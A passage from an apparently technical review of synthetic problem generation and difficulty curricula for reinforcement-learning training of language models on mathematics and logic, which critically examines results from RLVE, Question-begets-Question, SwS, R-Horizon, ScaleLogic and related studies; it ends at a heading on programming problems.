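A generator needs no hints, because a program can change its difficulty parameter during training. A curriculum is a rule for which difficulty the model sees at which point. Motwani and colleagues moved through chain lengths in a fixed order. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, let the model's results decide when each of their 400 generators moves up:

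1. Every generator starts at level 0, its easiest.
2. For each training problem, the program picks a generator at random, then a level at random from that generator's current range.
3. The model makes 16 attempts. If the problem came from the top of the range, the program adds the results to a running count.
4. Once the count reaches 128 attempts, the program checks the accuracy. At 90% or more, it adds the next level to the range. Either way, the count starts again.
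5. The range holds at most four levels, so adding a fifth removes the easiest.

In the sorting task, for example, the list has 3 numbers at level 0, about 8 at level 10 and about 20 at level 20. Some verifiers give partial credit. For sorting, the reward is the share of numbers in the right place, raised to the tenth power, so a list of 20 with two numbers swapped earns 0.35. Attempts in the same group can therefore earn different rewards even when none is fully correct.

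The 90% threshold is high compared with the 50% target, and in a full range the model has already passed three of the four levels at 90% or better. But with 16 attempts, a problem with a 90% solve rate still produces a mix of correct and incorrect answers 81% of the time. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, discards groups with identical rewards and draws replacements, so problems that have become too easy take time but aren't used in the updates.

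To compare adaptive and static difficulty, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With a fixed range of levels 0 to 1, the model soon learned to solve every problem, and the share of useful groups fell to zero. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable and learning was slow. Adaptive difficulty did as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range exactly matched the test on the same task.

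They then trained four models on 256 generators together and tested them on 50 held-out generators. Adaptive difficulty beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every model, but the fixed range was a rather weak baseline. After 400 updates, adaptive training had reached levels between 0 and 12, depending on the generator, and the test used only levels 0 to 4, so training on the fixed range spent much of its time on problems far too hard to be useful. Still, the spread in levels shows how difficult it would be to choose one good range for all the generators by hand. In some generators, a model never reached 90% even at level 0, and the method has no easier problems to give it.

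All four models also did steadily better on the held-out generators as the number of training generators rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 256 under the same conditions. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so the improvement must come from variety. This fits the failure of Bao and colleagues' 5,000 extra problems, which closely resembled the old ones.

In two further experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained models on problems from all 400 generators and tested them on six ordinary benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench, OMEGA-500 (also mathematics), LiveCodeBench, and a set of difficult logic and reasoning tasks. The first experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. About 1,100 more hours with RLVE raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for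 3,600 hours raised it by only 0.49.

The paper plots separate curves for AIME, OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench but gives a number only for the average, so the gain in competition mathematics could be larger or smaller than 3.37 points. The comparison also changes both the problems and the rule for choosing their difficulty. The model had already exhausted the original 136,000 problems, so any large set of sound new ones might have helped.

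The second experiment is a fairer test of the data. It started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning for reasoning, and compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, for the same number of updates. RLVE's average was about two points higher. The results differed by benchmark:

| Benchmark | RLVE compared with DeepMath-103K |
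|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | About equal, with a peak roughly one point higher |
| OlympiadBench | Higher |
| LiveCodeBench (pass@8) | Higher |

The average favours RLVE partly because two of the six tests aren't mathematics, while DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics. Still, it is impressive that RLVE matched DeepMath-103K on AIME without using any AIME-style problems. Zeng and colleagues also point out that DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. They describe the work of writing 400 generators by hand as substantial but don't estimate its cost.

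### Question-begets-Question: variants of problems the model mostly solves

An AIME problem has no level to turn up. In Question-begets-Question, Bao and colleagues used solve rates to decide which problems GPT-5-mini should rewrite. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B after its supervised fine-tuning on solutions to old AIME problems, and repeated this cycle 20 times:

1. The model attempts each available problem 16 times. The ones it solves 8 to 15 times become seeds. In the first round, 133 of the 1,005 old AIME problems qualify.
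2. For each seed, GPT-5-mini chooses three of five rewriting operators and writes a variant with each. The variant's answer must differ from the seed's.
3. The model attempts every variant 16 times. A program selects 300, favouring solve counts near 8 and keeping at least one usable variant of each seed.
4. GRPO trains the model on the 300 problems for 150 updates, using only the final answers.
5. The model attempts the 300 again. The ones it now solves 8 to 15 times become the next seeds, and the rest leave the cycle.

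The operators change a problem's structure but keep its main idea and roughly its difficulty. Bao and colleagues illustrate them with simple examples (the answers are in brackets):

| Operator | Seed | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise, then specialise | How many zeros end 100! in base 10? (24) | How many end it in base 12? (48) |
| Add up several cases | In how many ways can 20 be an ordered sum of 4 positive whole numbers? (969) | What is the total for sums of 1, 2 and 3 numbers? (191) |
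| Ask for something else | What is the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15? (84) | What is the radius of its inscribed circle? (4) |
| Reverse the problem | How many pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy 20m + 12n = 2012? (34) | What is the smallest c for which 20m + 12n = c has exactly 5 such pairs? (272) |
| Add a layer | What remainder does 7²⁰²⁴ leave on division by 100? (1) | What remainder does 7²⁰²⁴ + 3²⁰²⁴ leave? (82) |

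The full run produced 6,000 training problems and took 3,000 updates. The other runs in this table that used new problems had the same number of updates or slightly fewer. The scores are for AIME 2025 and 2026 together:

| Training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.62% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on old AIME problems | 9.48% |
| Static augmentation (GRPO on the old problems, then on one batch of similar ones) | 12.05% |
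| Question-begets-Question, all 6,000 problems shuffled | 14.44% |
| Question-begets-Question, in the original order | 16.46% |
| The whole cycle again, with seeds solved 1 to 7 times | 11.35% |
| The whole cycle again, with seeds solved 1 to 15 times | 11.91% |

Even when shuffled, the new problems beat static augmentation by 2.4 points. They are also more varied, scoring 1.59 against 1.25 on a measure of how many effectively different problems each family contains. Keeping them in order adds another two points, or about one more problem solved out of 60. This comparison is well designed because both runs used the same problems and only the order changed.

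The advantage from ordering appeared late. After 2,400 updates, the ordered run scored 13.58% and the shuffled run 13.79%. The ordered run then climbed to 15.77% and 17.08% at the last two checkpoints, while the shuffled run stayed around 14%. Bao and colleagues conclude that the curriculum removes the ceiling on learning and see no sign of the improvement levelling off, but both claims rest on the final 600 updates of one run. They tested each finished model three times, which measures variation from sampling answers but not how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

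The comparison of seeds shows a larger difference, about five points. Bao and colleagues take this to mean that models learn most from variants of problems they can mostly get right. The model trains on the variants rather than the seeds, and in all the runs the selection step targets variants with solve counts near 8 out of 16. Their explanation is that variants of hard seeds tend to be too hard as well, so fewer of them produce mixed groups.

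Faulty problems could also explain the difference, as Havrilla and colleagues suspected when their own hardest problems made poor starting points. GPT-5-mini supplies the answers, and the only check on them that Bao and colleagues describe is that they differ from the seed's. Faults could build up over 20 rounds of hard seeds. The harder-seed run fits this pattern, since it reached 14.17% halfway through and then lost nearly all of its gain. Checking the stored answers in each run would show whether faults built up.

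### The 499 problems the model had never solved

Bao and colleagues also claim that their model learned to solve harder problems it had never seen in training. They tested it on 499 real problems on which the fine-tuned model had scored zero before the curriculum began. Afterwards, it solved them in 5.3% of attempts.

Judging by the counts, these problems come from the 1,005 old AIME problems. The fine-tuned model solved 133 of those between 8 and 15 times out of 16, and 362 between 1 and 7 times. That leaves 510, which is consistent with 499 that it never solved and 11 that it always solved. The only other real problems in the experiment are the 60 in the test set.

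If so, the model had already seen most of the 499 during supervised fine-tuning, which made three passes over GPT-5-mini's solutions to 963 of the 1,005 problems. That left out only 42 problems, so at least 457 of the 499 had appeared in training with full solutions. The 499 are new only in that the curriculum never used them as seeds. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to use solutions it had already imitated, which would be a much weaker result than transfer to unseen problems.

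The starting score of 0% also results partly from how the problems were chosen. A model with a true solve rate of 3% on a problem fails all 16 attempts 61% of the time. Many problems in the set probably had small solve rates above zero, so the same model would have scored above 0% on a second test without further training.

The other solve counts allow a rough estimate of that second score. The expected rate on the unsolved problems is about the number of problems solved exactly once, divided by 17 × 499. Bao and colleagues don't report that number, but if it was 120 of the 362, the model would have scored about 1.4%. Even if all 362 had been solved exactly once, the score would be only 4.3%. The rise to 5.3% is therefore probably more than a statistical effect, but the real gain is smaller than it looks.

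The paper also reports no comparison with the other training methods on these problems. The shuffled run, or plain GRPO on the old problems, might have reached a similar score. The 16.46% score on the 2025 and 2026 exams is much better evidence of transfer, because neither the fine-tuning nor the curriculum used those problems.

### Building new problems from failures

Weakness-driven synthesis starts from the opposite idea, that a model's failures show what it needs to practise. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained each model with ordinary reinforcement learning and recorded its accuracy on every problem in each pass through the data. They counted a problem as a weakness if accuracy never reached 50% and trended downward. Taken literally, this rule excludes problems the model never solves, because their accuracy stays at zero instead of falling.

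Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then extracted the concepts behind the failed problems and combined them into new problems. Topics with higher failure rates received more new problems. A separate reasoning model answered each problem several times, and Liang and colleagues kept the problem only if at least half of the answers agreed. Finally, they had the model in training attempt the remaining problems and kept only those it solved roughly 25% to 75% of the time. This filter also removes many problems with wrong reference answers, because the model in training would rarely make the same mistake as the model that supplied the answer.

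Each model then trained on its original problems plus 40,000 new ones. The comparison model continued on the original problems for the same number of updates. The AIME scores here are averages over 32 attempts:

| Qwen2.5 model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original problems | 66.0% | 31.3% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| 3B, with new problems | 69.6% | 34.8% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
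| 7B, original problems | 78.4% | 41.6% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| 7B, with new problems | 82.6% | 49.6% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| Math-7B, original problems | 78.8% | 43.6% | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Math-7B, with new problems | 83.8% | 47.7% | 25.9% | 18.2% |
| 32B, original problems | 85.6% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| 32B, with new problems | 89.4% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 31.8% |

The new problems helped in every comparison except for the smallest model on AIME 2024. The overall gains across eight tests, 10.0 points for the 7B model and 7.7 for the 32B model, are somewhat inflated because they count only one attempt at each AIME problem. On a single attempt, the 32B model's AIME 2025 score rose from 6.7% to 40.0%. Averaging 32 attempts instead lowers the overall gains to about 8.3 points for the 7B model and 4.3 for the 32B model, which are still substantial.

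These gains show that the new problems helped, but not that it was better to start from the model's failures, because the control model got no new problems. A more relevant experiment used 40,000 existing problems from Big-Math, a large collection, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the model's failures. The problems resembling failures gave better results across all the tests and on the competition tests alone. But the model quickly mastered the random problems, so the others may have helped mainly because they were harder, not because they targeted particular weaknesses.

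Liang and colleagues also tested the 7B model on the problems it had consistently failed. After training on the new set, it solved 20% more of them in intermediate algebra, its weakest area, and 5% more in geometry and precalculus than after continued training on the original problems. The new set still included the failed problems, but the model saw each one only a quarter as often, so the practice on related problems probably helped.

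They then varied the difficulty of the new problems. Problems the model solved 5 to 7 times out of 8 gave the fastest improvement at first, even on competition tests, but the gains soon stopped. Problems it solved 1 to 4 times took longer to help but kept helping for longest. This doesn't quite match the peak at 50% that Li and colleagues found. A problem the model solves 25% of the time at the start may pass through 50% during training, while the model has little left to learn from one it already solves 75% of the time. The best starting difficulty therefore probably depends on how long the training lasts.

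The method worked less well when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote and answered its own new problems. Its average over the eight tests rose by 1.2 points, but its scores fell from 21.6% to 19.8% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2025. Liang and colleagues note that its original training data was already tailored to AIME. They also suspect that the new problems, like those Llama wrote for the main experiments, were too simple.

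The two methods have more in common than Bao and colleagues imply when they present their result as contradicting this approach. Both train on problems that the current model solves about half the time, or within a band around that rate, but they create those problems differently. *SwS* takes only the concepts from a failed problem, so the new problem can be much easier. A Question-begets-Question variant keeps the seed's main idea, so a model that can't find that idea will probably fail the variant too.

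The starting points also differed greatly. In *SwS*, most of the smaller models' failures came from MATH, where the 7B model already did well, and the method generated new problems only once. Bao and colleagues' model had trouble with most of the AIME problems in its pool, and their method built on its own output for 20 rounds. When a model fails a problem in a mostly familiar subject, it may be ready to learn what it missed, but an AIME problem it fails may just be far too hard. No experiment here has tried both kinds of seed with the same problem writer and filters.

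### Easier versions of failures, harder versions of successes

*Bidirectional Curriculum Generation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both. When the model being trained, Qwen3-8B Base, failed a problem, a DeepSeek model wrote an easier version or one that reversed the question. When Qwen solved a problem, the DeepSeek model wrote a harder version or moved the idea to another branch of mathematics. The easier and reversed versions went into the training set, while the harder ones formed Qwen's next test. A problem that Qwen still failed after more than three rounds went into the training set unchanged.

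The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the GRPO arithmetic doesn't apply. It can learn from a problem it never solves, because the training data includes a worked solution. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that learning is fastest when difficulty equals ability, but the proof assumes a formula for learning speed that already peaks there.

Their experiment is more informative. They divided the final 5,873 problems by a difficulty rating from 1 to 10 and trained a separate model on each part:

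| Training problems | Number | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 5 | 4,663 | 61.7% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Rated 5 or higher | 1,210 | 55.9% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| All | 5,873 | 60.1% | 30.0% | 40.0% |

The full set has the best average, which Hu and colleagues take as support for using both directions, but the separate scores are less clear. The easier problems did best on OlympiadBench, the harder ones did best on AIME 2024, and the full set led only on AIME 2025, by two problems. The OlympiadBench result is the most reliable because that benchmark is much larger than a single AIME set. The easier problems beat the harder ones there by almost six points, but they also had nearly four times as many examples.

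## Longer chains of steps and richer rules

The generators described so far mostly make problems harder by making them bigger, with more digits or a larger grid. Generators can also add a kind of step that the easier problems didn't need, such as splitting an argument into cases.

### Chains of grade-school problems

Motwani and colleagues lengthen problems without adding new kinds of step. They replace a number in each GSM8K problem with the answer to the previous one and recompute everything that follows. One of their five-problem chains, slightly shortened, runs like this:

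1. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. What does she make? ($18)
2. Ella earns [answer 1] for 3 hours of dog walking. What would she earn for 12 hours? ($72)
3. Peter buys [answer 2] popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. What does he pay? ($20)
4. Fred makes [answer 3] gallons of root beer, loses 4, 7 and 5 gallons, and shares the rest equally with three guests. How much does each person get? (1 gallon)
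5. Craig has $40. He buys six squirt guns at $2 each and [answer 4] packs of water balloons at $3 each. What is left? ($25)

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got the first three right. It then divided Peter's $20 by 4, started Fred with 5 gallons instead of 20, and subtracted the number of guests from the amount of root beer. Its final answer was −20. After training on chains, it answered 25.

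The model solved 82.79% of single problems. If mistakes were independent, it should have solved 0.8279², or 68.5%, of two-problem chains. It solved 35.06%. The table gives accuracy by chain length, and all the trained models in it used the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prediction for independent errors) | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 47.0% | 38.9% |
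| None (measured) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Lengths 1 to 5 in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Practice on single problems barely helped with chains. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires a separate skill, which includes keeping track of earlier results and reusing them. They write the chance of still being right after problem j as

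sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

where p is the success rate on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of the extra skill at position j. If errors were independent, every σ would be 1.

The table implies that σ for the second problem rises from 0.51 before training to 0.79 after the curriculum. For the third problem it rises from 0.69 to 0.72, for the fourth it rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and for the fifth it falls from 0.64 to 0.61, though the values for long chains rest on few successes. The biggest improvement is at the first link. The model may mainly have learned to handle a chained question at all, which is a more modest skill than keeping track of more and more results. Some of the original gap may also come from the substitution itself, which can put awkward numbers into a problem that was easy with round ones.

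The curriculum model also did better than the original model on unseen chains of six, seven and eight problems, even when both models had 128 attempts at each chain. Training on single problems gave no such advantage. Motwani and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities instead of just making rare successes more common. The result is good evidence of this for chains, but they didn't run the same test on competition problems.

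### Exponential and linear batch sizes

Training only on chains of five problems didn't work well, and Motwani and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why. The model is rewarded only at the end of a chain, and only if it solved every problem in it. If it starts with a 50% chance of solving each problem, it completes a chain of 10 once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a chain of 20 about once in a million. The batch of attempts needed for a reliable update grows in the same proportion, exponentially with the length of the chain.

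A curriculum adds a problem to the chain only once the model gets the current last one right with probability 1 − ε. To finish a chain of length H with probability c, the model needs (1 − ε)ᴴ = c, which makes ε roughly −ln(c)/H. Successes are now common at every stage, but failures become rare near the end of each one. An update needs both successes and failures, for the same reason that middling solve rates were the most useful in GRPO, so the batch has to grow in proportion to 1/ε. For c = 50%, 1/ε is about 15 for a chain of 10 and 29 for a chain of 20, so doubling the length roughly doubles the batch instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

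The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that each position in the chain has its own parameters, so practice on short chains can improve p but not the σ of later positions. It also assumes that the model forgets nothing as it moves on, that success rates start well away from 0 and 1, and that the gradient doesn't fade too quickly as the model approaches mastery.

The scores fit the assumption about separate parameters quite well, although it sounds the least realistic. After training on chains of up to two, the model had a better p and σ₂. If nothing else had changed, its accuracy on chains of three, four and five should have been about 33%, 12% and 6%, and the measured accuracy was 29%, 12% and 6%.

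The experiment is a weak test of the exponential part of the theory, though. At length five the untrained model still succeeded 3.6% of the time, so up to 44% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one success. The theory also predicts that training on a random mix of lengths is only about H times slower than a curriculum, but the model trained that way did far worse than the untrained model. Each update used a single problem, so that run may have been unstable.

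Long chains don't need to make up an equal share of the data. In a smaller experiment with chains of up to four problems, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains and added single problems instead. Accuracy at length four was 16.1%, compared with 16.6% for equal shares, but training took 24% more tokens than with equal shares.

### What the chains did for other tests

| Test | Before | Single GSM8K problems | Chains of up to five |
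|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.20% | 66.20% | 69.20% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.10% | 6.88% | 10.52% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.77% | 2.71% | 3.02% |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (GSM8K problems with two extra clauses) | 43.08% | 47.60% | 52.00% |
| LongBench-v2 (questions about very long texts) | 35.00% | 35.30% | 37.90% |
| Propositional logic from Reasoning Gym | 22.90% | 12.40% | 47.10% |
| Geometry from Reasoning Gym | 3.70% | | 2.60% |
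| Game of Life from Reasoning Gym | 76.20% | | 74.90% |

The middle column matters most, because training on ordinary GSM8K problems also raises the competition scores. Chaining adds a further 3.0 points on MATH-500, 3.6 on AIME 2024 (about one problem) and 0.3 on AIME 2025 (a tenth of a problem). The 2024 exam is also more likely than the 2025 exam to have been in the Qwen2.5 models' training data. The baseline seems to be the 200-update run that opens the curriculum, while the full curriculum had 1,000 updates, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

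The gain in propositional logic is much more striking, especially because practice on single problems made the model worse at it. The model did slightly worse on geometry and the Game of Life with chains.

Motwani and colleagues also drew each AIME problem's solution as a graph of calculations. The newly solved problems had deeper graphs on average than those the model could already solve (10.3 levels against 6.75) but narrower ones (4.7 against 8). This would be expected if the chains had taught the model to carry results through more steps. But the averages appear to come from only three newly solved problems and four already solved ones.

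Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on chains of up to three problems, improved from 11.8% to 35.3% on two-problem chains. Its AIME average rose from 2.09% to 3.18%, but training on single problems alone had already raised it to 2.87%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 64.88% on GSM-Symbolic P2 after training on chained MATH problems and 64.96% after training on unchained ones. So the improvement on chains also appears in other models, but there is little sign that chaining adds much to their scores on ordinary tests.

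### Chains for a stronger model

In *R-Horizon*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested chaining on R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1 and already did well on competition problems. Their method keeps the original numbers but writes one of them in terms of the previous problem's answer. If the first answer is 809 and the second problem needs the number 4, the second problem refers to "answer 1 minus 805".

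They also found that accuracy on chains is lower than it would be if errors were independent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3% on single AIME 2025 problems, which predicts about 51% on chains of five, but it scored 24.6%. Their analysis makes it less likely that the missing skill is mostly carrying numbers from one problem to the next. Accuracy also fell below the prediction when they put several unrelated problems in one prompt, although linked problems were harder still. Most errors came from solving the individual problems, and relatively few came from working out the hidden number. Models also often stopped before reaching the last problem and tended to spend too many tokens on the early ones.

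Lu and colleagues then trained R1-Qwen-7B with GRPO on single problems or on chains:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average | Average on chained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 48.3% | 33.3% | 90.2% | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 57.9% | 47.9% | 95.9% | 74.3% | 21.3% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 65.4% | 49.6% | 94.1% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
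| Chains of four | 94.6% | 62.9% | 45.4% | 91.9% | 73.7% | 43.2% |
| Lengths 1 to 4 mixed | 96.8% | 57.1% | 44.2% | 93.1% | 72.8% | 43.1% |

The headline gain of 7.5 points is on AIME 2024, from training on chains of two problems. On AIME 2025 the gain over training on single problems is 1.7 points, and scores on the other two ordinary tests fall slightly. Training on chains of four gave much better results on chained tests, but worse results than training on single problems on three of the four ordinary tests. Training on longer chains evidently teaches the model to handle longer chains, but going beyond two problems doesn't seem to help it solve a single hard one.

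The chains of two may have helped simply by making problems that had become too easy useful again for GRPO. A model that solves each of two problems 90% of the time solves both about 81% of the time. Chaining would then be a way to reuse old problems with little effort. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, report that combined problems from a MATH training set gave better results than the original problems for models of several sizes. They suggest that combining problems also indirectly rewards correct intermediate steps.

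Hiding a number, unlike recomputing the answers, can let a model solve the last problem without solving the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues noticed that models often got the last problem right after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be impossible, and they suspect that the models had seen the problems before. Some hidden numbers are also easy to guess. One of their examples asks about a 13th root of unity that isn't equal to the hidden number, which is 1, and problems of this type nearly always exclude 1. By default the reward depended only on the last answer, so a correct guess earned the full reward. Requiring both answers to be right raised the average on chained tests from 36.5% to 40.2% and hardly changed the scores on ordinary tests.

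### Chains that mix operations

A chain also gets harder when its steps differ. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on exercises with data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step exercise might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer one might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

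Single-step training helped a little with long sequences when every step was an insertion. It gave little or no gain when insertions and deletions alternated at random, including on sequences with many switches between the two. The hardest exercises required the model to work out several branches separately and then combine them, and single-step training left accuracy near zero on all but small problems. Training on whole sequences worked much better in all three cases, and the model remained as good at single steps. But the model improved only modestly on tasks that needed a skill missing from the training data.

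He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a sequence fails. If the model gets a single step wrong 1% of the time, a sequence of 20 steps fails at most 20% of the time, provided that the situations in the single-step exercises resemble those in the sequence. Switching operations and merging branches create situations that single-step exercises rarely or never include, so the bound weakens or no longer applies. Conversely, a model that completes whole sequences must be getting their first steps right. These experiments didn't include competition mathematics.

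### ScaleLogic: a ladder of logics

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, varied length and kind of step separately and then tested the results on mathematics. Their generator, ScaleLogic, gives the model a list of facts and rules and four candidate statements, exactly one of which follows from them. For example:

> Alice is red. If Alice is red, then Alice is tall. If Alice is tall, then Alice is quick.

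"Alice is quick" follows in two steps, so its proof has depth 2. The program works backwards from each candidate to build a full proof, then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule. The real puzzles use random strings such as "abcde" instead of "red" and "tall", so the model can't rely on world knowledge.

The depth D is one difficulty parameter. The other is the set of logical words that the rules may use, with each level keeping all the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning switched off, and counted the updates T it needed to reach 90% accuracy on new puzzles. In every logic, T grew roughly as Dᵞ:

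| Logic | Example of a new rule | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then | If Alice is tall, then Alice is quick | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| With "and" | If Alice is tall and red, then Alice is quick | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" | If Alice is tall, then Alice is not slow | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| With "or" | If Alice is tall, then Alice is quick or loud | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| With "for all" | Anyone who is tall is quick | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

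In the simplest logic, each extra step takes about as much work as the one before. An "or" is harder because the solver has to rule out one alternative or show that both lead to the same conclusion. With "for all", the solver also has to choose whom to apply a rule to, and may need to use the same rule more than once.

The extra training isn't due to longer text. If-then puzzles of depth 96 are about 3,000 tokens long and took 80 updates, while "for all" puzzles of depth 8 average 744 tokens and took 98. Adding empty phrases such as "and True" to the if-then rules left the exponent about the same. The exact exponents are less certain, since each curve comes from a few depths, mostly with one run at each, and the "for all" puzzles only go up to depth 14.

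A curriculum helped here too, as Motwani and colleagues would predict. In the logic with "and", γ was 1.33 with a curriculum, 1.70 with depths mixed at random and 2.36 with only the deepest puzzles. But even with only the deepest puzzles, the training required didn't grow exponentially with depth, perhaps because the puzzles were multiple-choice. A model that guesses among four statements is rewarded a quarter of the time at any depth, so the reward signal never vanishes as it does on a long chain with a numerical answer.

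### Eight benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on five sets of mathematics problems, on Minerva (university-level quantitative problems), and on two sets of science questions. The scores are averages over eight attempts. The two middle columns are the fairest comparison because the numbers of updates are similar:

| Benchmark | Before | If-then, depth 96 (80 updates) | "For all", depth 8 (98 updates) | "For all", depth 14 (414 updates) |
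|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% | 80.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 23.8% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.3% | 55.2% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| Minerva | 40.2% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6% | 44.3% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
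| Average | 49.4% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 60.1% |

Training on puzzles with the richest logic raised the average by 10.66 points, a large gain given that the puzzles are about people with nonsense properties. The gain was largest on AIME 2024 (22 points) and smallest on Minerva (3.5), where knowledge of science probably matters more. With about the same number of updates, training on "for all" puzzles raised the average by 6.3 points and training on if-then puzzles raised it by 2.3. The "for all" puzzles' advantage was 11 points on AIME 2024 but less than one on AIME 2025.

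With the simpler logics, the gains from added depth soon leveled off. If-then puzzles averaged 51.0% at depth 24 and 51.7% at depth 96. With "and", the average went from 51.1% at depth 8 to 52.0% at depth 28. With "not", it peaked at 53.9% at depth 20 and then fell. But with "for all", it rose at every depth tested. Wang and colleagues also saw gains level off with 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle that grows with the number of variables. The average reached 54.2% with ten variables and stayed there with twelve.

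Several controls make these gains more convincing. When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, the benchmark average stayed at 49.4%, and with random rewards it fell to 48.1%. Imitating correct proofs produced a model that solved 97% of new puzzles but averaged only 24.1% on the benchmarks. Maniparambil and colleagues got their largest AIME gain from imitation, but their model imitated the long reasoning of a stronger model, while these proofs were short and came from a program. The larger Qwen3-8B improved by 9.6 points with the richest logic. Wang and colleagues also trained a Ministral model and found the same ordering of exponents for three of the logics. They report no benchmark scores for it, so the evidence for transfer comes only from Qwen models.

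One example from Wang and colleagues suggests what the richer puzzles teach. A MATH-500 problem asks for how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. Squaring gives x² + (4 − k)x + 4 = 0, which has a single root when k is 0 or 8. The original model stopped there and answered 2. But k = 0 makes log(kx) undefined, and every negative k also works because one of its two roots makes x + 2 negative. For k = −1, the roots are −1 and −4, and only −1 is allowed. The answer is therefore 501. The trained model found it in seven of eight attempts and the original in none. A puzzle with "or" also requires checking each case, although Wang and colleagues presumably picked an example that shows this well.

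### Length against kind of reasoning

Increasing the depth of if-then puzzles from 16 to 96 raised the benchmark average by less than two points. In the *R-Horizon* experiments, going from two problems to four lowered the average. Longer chains kept improving Motwani and colleagues' small model on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but that model could hardly solve two linked problems at the start. The most likely explanation is that length helps until a model can keep a chain of reasoning coherent, after which it needs practice with other kinds of steps.

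The evidence for richer rules is stronger, but some of the gain may come from longer responses. On "for all" puzzles of depth 8, Qwen3-4B's responses grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens during training. The model can already reason at length when its built-in reasoning mode is on, and the puzzles may partly have taught it to do so with the mode off. In the SSLogic tests, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning started far above the 43.8% here on AIME 2024, although it is a larger model. Matching the number of updates doesn't rule out this explanation, because the richer puzzles also prompt more reasoning per update. Testing it would require comparing the logics at equal response lengths on the benchmarks, or repeating the training on a model that already reasons at length.

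Neither approach adds new mathematics. Chaining only links existing problems from GSM8K or harder collections, and the logic puzzles have no mathematical content. A useful next experiment would combine the two by building chains of math problems in which some links require a case split or a general rule, then comparing them with equally long chains whose links need only addition or subtraction.

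## Synthetic programming problems

Programming problems already mix arithmetic, case splits and general rules. A correct program has to give the right result for every allowed input, and a computer can check the program by running it. But these problems take more work to generate than mathematics problems, because each one needs a set of tests with inputs and correct outputs, rather than just an answer.

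### Tests and the wrong programs they let through

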